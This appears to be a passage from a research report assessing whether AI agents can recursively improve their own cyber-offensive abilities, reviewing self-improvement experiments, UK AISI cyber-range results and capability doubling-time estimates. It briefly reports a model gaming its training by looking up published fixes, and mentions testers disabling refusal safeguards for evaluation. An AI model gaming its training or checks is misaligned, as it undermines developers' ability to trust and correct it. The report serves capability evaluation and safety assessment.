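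Other projects are still receiving invalid reports. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting vulnerability reports for its open-source products under its bounty programme, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google was offering money and curl no longer was, which may explain part of the difference. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

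The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has been preparing guidance and policy templates for maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The guidance may help with junk reports but is less likely to help a project like curl, where most reports are accurate and there are too many for the people available.

### Why defence has a weaker signal

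Defenders who look for flaws in their own software can use the same checks as attackers. Patches are harder to check. One working input proves that a vulnerability exists, but a patch is only good if no input triggers the flaw and the program still does everything it should.

Rerunning the original exploit tests only one way of reaching the flaw. Ullah and colleagues note that many inputs can trigger the same vulnerability and many patches can fix it, so comparing a patch with a single reference patch doesn't work either. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces new fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for anything the fixes missed and for similar mistakes nearby.

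Automated tests can show whether a patch has broken something, but only for behaviour that someone thought to test. The Xiaomi developers warn that the tests for coding tasks may miss required behaviour or reject valid solutions. A plausible patch can also introduce a vulnerability. In the one OSS Scanner report that was completely wrong, the proposed change to curl would have created the vulnerability the report described.

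Protecting a network is even harder to score, because a defender never definitively wins, as Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. Researchers who train defensive agents in simulated networks therefore usually invent a score, with penalties for compromised machines and for disruptive actions such as restoring one. They have to decide how many restored machines are worth one compromised machine, and the agent learns to follow that trade-off.

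Such scores can also miss intrusions. In many simulators, the attacker and defender both act in each time step before the program calculates the score. If an attacker who controls two machines takes over a third and the defender restores it within the same step, the score counts only two. Bates and colleagues instead counted the largest number of machines compromised at any point in the step. By that measure, agents trained on simple scores tied to the goal of keeping machines safe generally did better than agents trained on elaborate ones, provided they encountered the rewarded situations often enough to learn from them. A usable signal for defence is therefore possible in a simulator, where researchers can see everything the attacker does.

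Nobody has that view of a real network. A month without alarms may mean that no one broke in or that no one noticed a break-in. Even careful searches afterwards leave this uncertain. For example, the search for early attacks exploiting Heartbleed covered traffic from only four sites.

Defenders can get a clearer signal by attacking themselves. Penetration testers know what they did, so they can count how much of it the defenders detected. Zhuo and colleagues want AI agents to do this continuously in closed cyber ranges and pass on what they learn to purely defensive systems. The detection rate would still cover only the attacks the testers tried, and a real intruder may try something else.

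## Experiments in which security agents improved themselves

A reliable check makes practice possible, but an agent improves only if practice changes something about it. The argument's second premise is that this happens on security tasks. Each public experiment changed the number of attempts, the written instructions, the rest of the scaffold or the model itself, and all of them found gains. Few tested whether one gain had helped to cause the next, or whether practice had only drawn out an ability the model had from the start.

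### Beginner puzzles

Wei and colleagues, the Princeton-led team that made the case for easy-to-run checks, provided an early demonstration. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, on capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high school students. After removing ten unsolvable puzzles, they had 54 for practice and 36 for the final test. The agent's only feedback was an automatic check of whether it had found the flag, and it had no help from people or a stronger model.

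The unchanged agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. Wei and colleagues then gave it a computing budget equivalent to eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. They tried five ways of spending this budget: more attempts, more steps per attempt, a prompt that the model rewrote after each failure, a workflow that the model redesigned in advance, and further training on the model's own successes. Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the share of puzzles solved by more than 40% in relative terms, to over 81%.

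Part of this gain came from trying again. The 58% is for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. If the agent had a 58% chance on every puzzle, two independent attempts would solve 82%. Repetition alone gains less than that when puzzles vary in difficulty, and rewriting the prompt did better than repetition alone. But each new prompt was for a single puzzle and didn't help with the next one.

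Training the agent's model on its own successes changed the agent more permanently. After a short period of training on its 33 successful runs from the practice puzzles, the model also did better on the unseen test puzzles. Longer training made its solutions more alike, and it then solved more practice puzzles at the first attempt but fewer when given many. This loss of variety could be a problem for any loop, because a model that keeps learning from its own successes may run out of new approaches to learn from. Wei and colleagues ran only one round of training, so their result doesn't show whether a second would have helped.

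The model and the test are long outdated. The test also had only 36 puzzles, so each one was worth almost three percentage points. The experiment is still useful evidence that a security agent can improve without outside help and at very little cost.

### Rewriting the agent for each target

By 2026 researchers were letting agents change more of themselves. In *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model stayed fixed but rewrote the scaffold after each failed attempt on a target. It diagnosed what had gone wrong and produced several revised versions of the agent, and the most promising became the starting point for the next generation. An automatic check determined whether an attempt had succeeded, while the model itself judged how close failed attempts had come.

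The Fudan University team tested four models on past competition puzzles, penetration-testing scenarios and real software flaws. The unchanged agent got 16 attempts at each target, the most that the self-rewriting agent could use, so the self-rewriting agent had no advantage from extra retries. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and test, the unchanged agent solved 29% of the tasks and the self-rewriting agent solved 43%. The self-rewriting agent did better in every combination, by between 5 and 39 percentage points. It also used 17.5% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

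More attempts would probably not have closed the gap, since going from 4 to 16 raised the unchanged agent's average by only 1.4 points. On one puzzle, which 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the original agent used its whole budget on a dead end, but a version three generations later solved it in 18 steps.

Within a single target, later attempts seem to have built on earlier ones, but the agent returned to its original form for every new target. The procedure for diagnosing failures and proposing changes also stayed the same, so the agent got better at its target without getting better at improving itself. Fan and colleagues did not study whether the changes would help on other targets, because existing benchmarks group their tasks too coarsely for that.

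They expected little carry-over between targets anyway. In ordinary programming, they argue, a better way of searching or editing code helps with most tasks, whereas each security target calls for different tools and reasoning. If they are right, each success contributes little to the next, which would limit compounding even when agents can succeed on every individual target with practice.

### Rewriting the instructions

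Ullah and colleagues found that lessons can carry over, at least among tasks of one kind. Their method, SelfOp, changes only the written guidance the agent reads. The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4-mini, and all the tasks came from CyberGym's collection of past flaws. After each batch of practice tasks, the same model analysed the successes and failures and edited the guidance.

On 80 tasks outside the practice set, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 38% to 55%. The same method raised the larger GPT-5.4's rate from 49% to 67.5%. The small model with improved instructions therefore outperformed the large one without them, although the large one costs 3.5 times as much per token. Repeating a test changed the score by only two or three points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of what the model wrote was about general working habits, such as what counts as evidence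 that an attempt has worked, rather than facts about particular flaws.

The method was also fairly cheap. Ullah and colleagues put the cost of one pass through all 1,507 CyberGym tasks at about $3,000. At that rate, the 128 practice attempts that produced the 55% result would cost roughly $250, not counting the analysis between batches. Running the 80 test tasks after every batch to measure progress cost more, at $1,400.

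The gains soon levelled off. SelfOp's stopping rule selected the instructions from the eighth of 14 batches. The best later version scored 56%, solving one more task out of 80 than the selected version. The sections the model added after the eighth batch mostly repeated existing advice. Success also depended on the details of the method, since two other versions of it ended at 35%, no better than the original agent.

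This result relied partly on human work. While analysing its practice attempts, the model could consult the original bug report, the developers' patch and a record of the crash. When the researchers removed these and left only the pass-or-fail result, performance still rose, from 36% to 45%. About half of the full gain therefore relied on existing knowledge about each flaw, which an agent looking for new flaws would not have.

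Instructions written by one model also helped the other:

| Who wrote the instructions | Success of GPT-5.4-mini | Success of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original prompt) | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 67.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini did ten points better with GPT-5.4's instructions than with its own, so its own efforts had stopped well short of what it could do. The result also supports one part of the case for recursion, since the more capable model was better at producing improvements. However, GPT-5.4's advantage came from OpenAI's training, not from an earlier round of SelfOp. The experiment did not test whether an agent that had improved its instructions was then better at writing the next set. The early levelling-off looks more like a model approaching the limit of what it could gain from instructions it wrote itself.

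### Training the model itself

The most expensive of these experiments changed the model's parameters. *MiMo-V2.6*, published by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi in October 2026, reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for one model, Pro, and $0.9 million for another, Flash. Of the practice tasks, 4% were in security and more than two-thirds were in programming. Xiaomi describes the work as "a practical step toward model self-improvement".

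In each security task, the model received a program with a known flaw and had to produce an input that would trigger it. The flaws came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and had already been confirmed by people. Whether the model had triggered the right flaw was determined by fixed rules. The table compares the new models with Xiaomi's previous one and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken.

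| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering a known flaw) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro (reproducing complex flaws) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench (stages of building an exploit) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym (complete exploits) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

Both new models did best on CyberGym, the benchmark closest to what they had practised, which takes its software flaws from the same source. Flash matched Pro there with less than a third as many parameters, but scored only a third as much on complete exploits. A plausible explanation is that practice brought both models close to the maximum on the practised skill, while building exploits depended more on the underlying model's ability.

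The comparison with MiMo-V2.5 can't show how much the practice contributed, because Xiaomi also changed the training before and after it. A smaller experiment in the same report separates the stages better. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, scored 5.7% on Xiaomi's own security test. After learning to imitate MiMo's work on a range of subjects, it scored 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks then raised the score to 47.0%. The second gain is good evidence that practice works, although the test tasks were of the same kind as the practice tasks. The first and larger gain came from imitating a stronger model, which doesn't improve the stronger model.

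*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) also concludes that training on automatically checked outcomes has improved ability the most, ahead of training on human demonstrations. But imitation can also produce large gains. The survey cites a model that completed 73% of the tasks in AutoPenBench after training on 1,000 penetration-testing walkthroughs, more than twice its previous rate. Fan and colleagues' best self-rewriting agent also reached 73% on that benchmark, with a different model and up to 16 attempts. A high score after self-improvement therefore doesn't show that self-improvement was necessary.

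In one respect, Xiaomi's models used a security skill to improve their own training. During early programming practice, MiMo had sometimes looked up a published fix instead of working one out. The developers therefore had an agent search the practice environments for ways to cheat, closed the loopholes it found, and repeated the search until it found no more. This presumably improved the training, and a more skilled agent might have found more loopholes, so better security skill could lead to a better model. Xiaomi did not measure how much this contributed. It also ran only one main round of reinforcement learning per model, so there was no later round in which to look for compounding.

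### Self-play in software repair

All of these security experiments relied on tasks that people had made or flaws that people had confirmed. A system that set its own tasks could avoid this reliance on people, as AlphaZero did in chess. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this for software repair in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. In this Meta-led project, a single 32-billion-parameter model alternated between planting bugs in real programs and repairing them. The bugs were ordinary faults with no particular connection to security, and the team used software tests to judge the results.

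The model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Both describe the problems in ordinary language. The model had not seen descriptions of this kind during self-play, so its skill carried over to a different form of task. Throughout training, it also outperformed a copy trained on human-written bug descriptions and tests.

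People still supplied the programs and some important ideas. When the researchers asked the model to plant bugs without further guidance, it tended to make trivial one-line changes that taught it little, so they had to tell it what kinds of changes to make. Their safeguards also rejected bugs that the tests could not reproduce.

Wei, Sun and colleagues trained another copy of the model only to repair bugs, using a stored collection from earlier self-play. It did worse than the model that kept producing new bugs as it learned. They conclude that sustained improvement needs a set of tasks that changes along with the model. That would be a kind of recursion, in which a better model sets itself more useful exercises. But the copy that only repaired bugs also couldn't learn from planting them, which may explain the difference.

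Another of their results makes the recursive explanation less convincing. They rewarded the model for planting bugs it could repair only some of the time, so that the difficulty would continue to match its ability as it improved. Removing that part of the reward made almost no difference. The researchers suspect the signal was too noisy to learn from. Either way, there is little evidence that the model got better at choosing its own exercises. *Peer Pressure* (2026) applies a similar approach to security by training attacker and defender models against each other, which matters mainly for defence.

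### The experiments compared

An automatic check judged the final result in all five experiments.

| Experiment | What could change | What people supplied | Gain | Cost | Did it help on new tasks? | Did one gain cause the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Attempts, steps, prompt, workflow or model | Puzzles | 58% to over 81% | Under $36 | Training did; prompts were specific to one puzzle | Unknown; one round of training |
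| Fan and colleagues | Scaffold | Puzzles, test networks and known flaws | 29% to 43% | 17.5% fewer tokens than 16 plain attempts | Not studied | Probably within one target; no evidence beyond it |
| Ullah and colleagues | Instructions | Known flaws, bug reports and patches | 38% to 55%; 49% to 67.5% | Roughly $250 for practice attempts | Yes, on similar tasks and with another model | No sign; gains levelled off |
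| *MiMo-V2.6* | Model | Confirmed flaws | 31% to 47% for the small model | $2.6 million and $0.9 million for the large models, all subjects | Yes, on similar tasks | Unknown; one main run per model |
| Wei, Sun and colleagues | Model | Real programs and strategies for planting bugs | 10.4 and 7.8 points | Reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model | Yes, on problems described in words | Possibly; other explanations remain |

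The sizes of the gains can't be compared because the tests, models and numbers of attempts differ. But together the experiments support the second premise well. Agents improved whether the researchers changed the instructions, the scaffold or the model, and in several cases they did better on tasks they had not practised. The evidence for compounding is much weaker. Only the self-play project compared continued improvement with training on material from an earlier stage.

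### Keeping the improver fixed

*SelfSearch* (2026) directly tests recursion in programming agents that revise their own code by having the original agent make all the changes. The original agent could read the records of earlier rounds and edit the latest code, but it never used the improved code to do its own work. The final agents solved fewer tasks than those produced by full self-revision, by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. The improved agents were therefore slightly better on average at making further improvements, although one of the GPT lineages did slightly better when the original agent made the changes. Removing access to the records of earlier rounds lowered the results by a similar amount, 2.1 and 2.9 points. Having these records therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as having a better improver.

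*Hyperagents* (2026) tests whether an agent's improvements in one subject help it improve in another. Agents that had already improved themselves on other tasks went through 200 more rounds of self-improvement on a new one, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The best of them scored 0.640 (uncertainty range 0.550 to 0.720), against 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for agents that began from scratch. The paper presents this as support for the possibility that improvements compound, but the difference was not statistically significant.

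These results suggest at most a weak feedback effect, and neither experiment involved security. The effect could be stronger in security, because checking is often easier there than in mathematics grading, or weaker, because the targets vary.

### Failures and uneven gains

Some self-improvement methods have done poorly on security tasks. ACE, a general method in which an agent builds a written playbook from experience, is the best documented case because two teams tried it independently. Fan and colleagues compared agents that had a shared playbook with unchanged agents, giving each four attempts per task. The playbook helped in six of their 16 combinations of model and test, made no difference in one and hurt performance in nine. Keeping a separate playbook for each target worked better, but not as well as rewriting the scaffold.

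Ullah and colleagues found that the original form of ACE learned too much from the single example solution supplied with each flaw. They then built a close variant with the same background information as SelfOp, and it scored 39%, compared with 38% for the unchanged agent. Both teams were promoting their own methods, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Still, their agreement is a reason not to assume that every procedure for learning from experience will work in security.

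*RecurSciBench* (2026), a broader study of scientific research agents, found no consistent gain from self-improvement. It compared 24 self-improved versions with the agents they started from. Changes in overall performance ranged from a 3.34% loss to a 2.62% gain, and half of the versions got worse. Every version did worse on at least eight of the 20 test tasks. The results depended heavily on the system. All six versions of one system improved, while all six versions of another got worse.

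A higher average can also hide lost abilities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, examined 16 agents that had rewritten their scaffolds for programming and general tasks. All 16 gained the ability to solve some tasks and lost the ability to solve others. One agent's reliability rose by 5.2 points even though it could no longer solve ten tasks it used to solve. Most of the gains in reliability also made the agents more expensive to run. If such losses accumulated over many rounds, they could cancel much of the benefit of each new improvement.

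Agents can't always tell which changes to keep. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes agents that chose between proposed revisions to their instructions and sometimes accepted ones that made them worse on unseen tasks. Stricter rules for accepting revisions let through fewer harmful ones but also rejected more of the useful ones. Instructions that helped one model often helped others too, as in Ullah and colleagues' experiment. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) adds that gains on familiar kinds of tasks often carry over only partly to less familiar ones.

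Luck can also look like improvement. An agent that tries many revisions and keeps the highest scorer will usually seem to have progressed, even if the revisions did nothing. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robotics, cites a study from the same year that attributed a substantial part of apparent self-improvement in language-model agents to lucky draws. Luck is less likely to explain the larger security results, because Fan and colleagues gave the unchanged agent as many attempts as the self-rewriting one, and Ullah and colleagues measured their gains on tasks that had not been used to choose the instructions. Luck could much more easily produce the differences of two or three points in the direct tests of recursion.

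## How quickly measured cyber capability has risen

The self-improvement experiments followed single agents for a few rounds. If gains also compound on a larger scale, each new generation of models should improve on the last by a wider margin or arrive sooner. The best models have improved fast. In late 2025 they placed well in puzzle contests, and a year later two of them broke into a simulated company network that specialists had built to resist attack. Whether the rise appears steady or accelerating depends a good deal on how each test works.

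### From puzzles to whole networks

For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live capture-the-flag contests. In the hardest, it finished 25th of 368 teams, one place behind the team ranked third in the world. The organisers had written new puzzles for the contests, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But Reworr and colleagues wrote that AI still needed human guidance to link separate break-ins into a complete attack.

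That limit lasted about five months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, had built a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure this. It simulates a small company's network, and a full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

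Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times, which looks like a breakthrough because no earlier model had finished it. It averaged 22 of 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which looks more like a solid improvement. Long chains of steps tend to produce this contrast, because a small rise in the success rate at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all 32 succeed with probability *p*³².

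| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

In real attempts, a failed step need not end the attack, because an agent can retry it or find a way around it. Still, when a test counts only complete attacks, a gradual rise in reliability can appear as a sudden jump in scores.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

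Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. Two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are somewhat better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

Both ranges were also easy targets. The models started with network access, faced no active defenders, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

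### Zero Energy

AISI built its next major range, Zero Energy, to be harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI told them only that goal.

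AISI tested three OpenAI models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% at the 95% confidence level, but the contrast with Sol is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had released Sol only in July. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

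The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. That comparison doesn't show how much faster the model was than a human attacker, because building a network is a different task from breaking into it.

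AISI was more struck by how the models got in. They designed experiments to test hypotheses about the systems they encountered, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. This work could contribute to recursive improvement, since a tool built for one target may help with another. But the range tested only whether each run reached its goal, not whether anything the models made was useful afterwards.

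Several conditions made the range easier than a real network of this kind:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- A standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
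- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.

The configuration mistake matters most for interpreting the result. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that they can take over a well-built network from inside, but weak evidence about whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The absence of defenders matters nearly as much, because some runs lasted more than a day and a real security team would have had that long to notice.

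Other differences could make the range either easier or harder to attack than real networks. It was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment of the kind most organisations accumulate. An attacker therefore had less to navigate but also fewer weak points to find.

The models may also be capable of more than the test recorded. AISI describes the result as a lower bound and says a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve it.

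Between April and November, the best models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended range to always beating a hardened one. Nobody can calculate a rate of progress from these results, because AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much.

### Real products without a planted flaw

In a second set of tests, Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, worked with OpenAI to compare two of the same models on real products. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that can be checked automatically, but Irregular does not plant flaws or prescribe how to reach the goal. Some challenges require using a known vulnerability, and others require finding a new one.

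Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rates by predicted difficulty were:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly with difficulty at each level below elite. The table's difficulty labels evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models, so the labels alone don't show that elite challenges are just one step harder than the level below.

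The advance looks real. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system, and memorised answers can't explain finding unknown flaws. Some of the findings were limited. For example, Irregular had turned off one of a browser's main protections, so a flaw found there would not have given an attacker control under ordinary settings.

Irregular's other suites show how much the choice of test affects the apparent speed of progress. On long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On shorter tasks simulating network attacks, it rose only from 94% to 100%, because Sol's score was already near the maximum.

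Sol scored 51% and Astra 52% on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, in Irregular's short-task suite. The suite has only 22 challenges across all subjects, so these scores are weak evidence, but they measure the ability that Zero Energy left out. A model that gets faster at taking over networks but no better at hiding may improve much less against a guarded network than against an unguarded one.

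Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that in expert-led tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI therefore rated Astra "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk. Both findings can be true, because the targets differed and "hardened" can describe very different systems.

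### Turning known flaws into exploits

Benchmarks have many more tasks than ranges do, so luck affects their results less. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux operating system and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. It proves success by retrieving a secret that it could reach only by running code without permission. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

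With a two-hour limit and the usual software protections off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, solved 15. Turning the protections on reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 solved just 7 tasks. Its attempts averaged 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so it may have stopped too early rather than lost ability.

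OpenAI has since published higher scores for newer models, but the scores for GPT-5.5 show why joining all the results into one curve would be misleading.

| Model | Wang and colleagues, two-hour limit | Figures published with later OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 30% |
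| GPT-6 Astra | – | 42% |

GPT-5.5 scored 13% in the earlier figures and 26% in the later ones, which appear in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The model was the same, so the difference must come from how the testers ran it, for example how long they let it work. In the later figures, the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol is from 26% to 30%. Comparing Sol's 30% with GPT-5.5's earlier 13% would wrongly suggest that ability had more than doubled.

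ExploitBench measures how far a model gets through the stages of building an exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for Sol. The company suspected that its models had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version.

Memorisation may not explain all of the drop from 100% to 39%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI also describes the result on the new set as a rate of arbitrary code execution, meaning the exploit could run any commands the attacker chose. That may be a stricter standard than the one used for the original score. With only 20 flaws, the uncertainty is also about 20 percentage points either way.

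Even so, 39% is a better guide to Astra's ability on fresh flaws than 100%. OpenAI says Astra did much better than Sol on the new set, so part of the progress remains when old material is removed. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days outside the task. OpenAI also reports a large gain on SRE-Bench, another recent benchmark, in which a model has to work out how a program operates without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88% of those tasks in one attempt, compared with 56% for Sol.

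### Time horizons

Once a model scores 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark can't measure further progress. Time horizons are an attempt to avoid that ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long human experts need. It can keep rising as long as testers can supply longer tasks.

To calculate one, testers estimate how long each task takes an expert, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to its success rate. A common choice of curve is

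*P*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*h*)^*b*),

where *L* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* measures how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

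AISI mainly uses an 80% success rate to estimate how long a task a model can complete. Its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, and each attempt can use up to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

The horizons of successive leading models can then be fitted to an exponential curve,

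*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI put *d* at 8 months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes performance in some areas as doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research made separate estimates with ten security professionals and a 50% success rate, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. METR, a research non-profit, measures horizons for software engineering in general.

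| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software engineering | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

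According to AISI, the best open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months, which is about how long one doubling takes at AISI's February rate.

AISI describes the fall in estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 as an acceleration. Some of the change may come from the choice of start date, since a curve that starts in late 2024, when progress was faster, will be steeper than one that includes earlier years. Lyptus's two estimates differ for this kind of reason, but they do suggest that progress sped up at some point around 2024. METR's results imply a fairly constant doubling time since late 2024, which suggests that the pace increased once rather than continuing to increase.

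Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well above AISI's trend. At a doubling every 4.7 months, it would take nearly two years to get from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight-hour tasks. Mythos Preview appeared about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison may overstate the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time, but AISI agrees that both new models substantially exceeded the trend. It could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

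### How far to trust the doubling times

AISI checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is reassuring, but the check varied only the models, and all the estimates use the same tasks.

AISI also recalculated each model's horizon 1,000 times, using random resamples of the tasks and runs. The upper end of the resulting range was very high for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Estimating a horizon requires finding the task length at which a model starts to fail, but these models almost never failed, and AISI's longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, was too short to find that length. The lower end is also uncertain, because a model that succeeds on six tasks out of six could have a true success rate of only about 61% on tasks of that length, well below the 80% that the measure requires.

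The human completion times are also approximate. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It had only a few timed attempts for the six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. An error that changed every horizon by the same factor would not affect the doubling time. But if experts tend to overestimate long tasks in particular, the recent horizons will be too high and progress will look faster than it was.

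A more basic objection is that the time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. AISI acknowledges that models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. A "one-hour" model therefore can't do everything an expert does in an hour, and adding a few tasks that are quick for people but hard for models could change its time horizon a good deal.

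The token limit, by contrast, probably hides some of newer models' advantage, because they gain more from large budgets. AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that results remain comparable over time, while its cyber ranges allow up to 100 million. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

These problems make the exact doubling times doubtful, but they don't undermine the general finding. AISI, Lyptus and METR all found doubling times of four to six months for recent years, even though they used different tasks. The horizons aren't a reliable measure of the change since April 2026, because AISI's longest tasks are now too easy for the leading models. The biggest jumps on the other tests also came in that period.

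### What a steep curve can show

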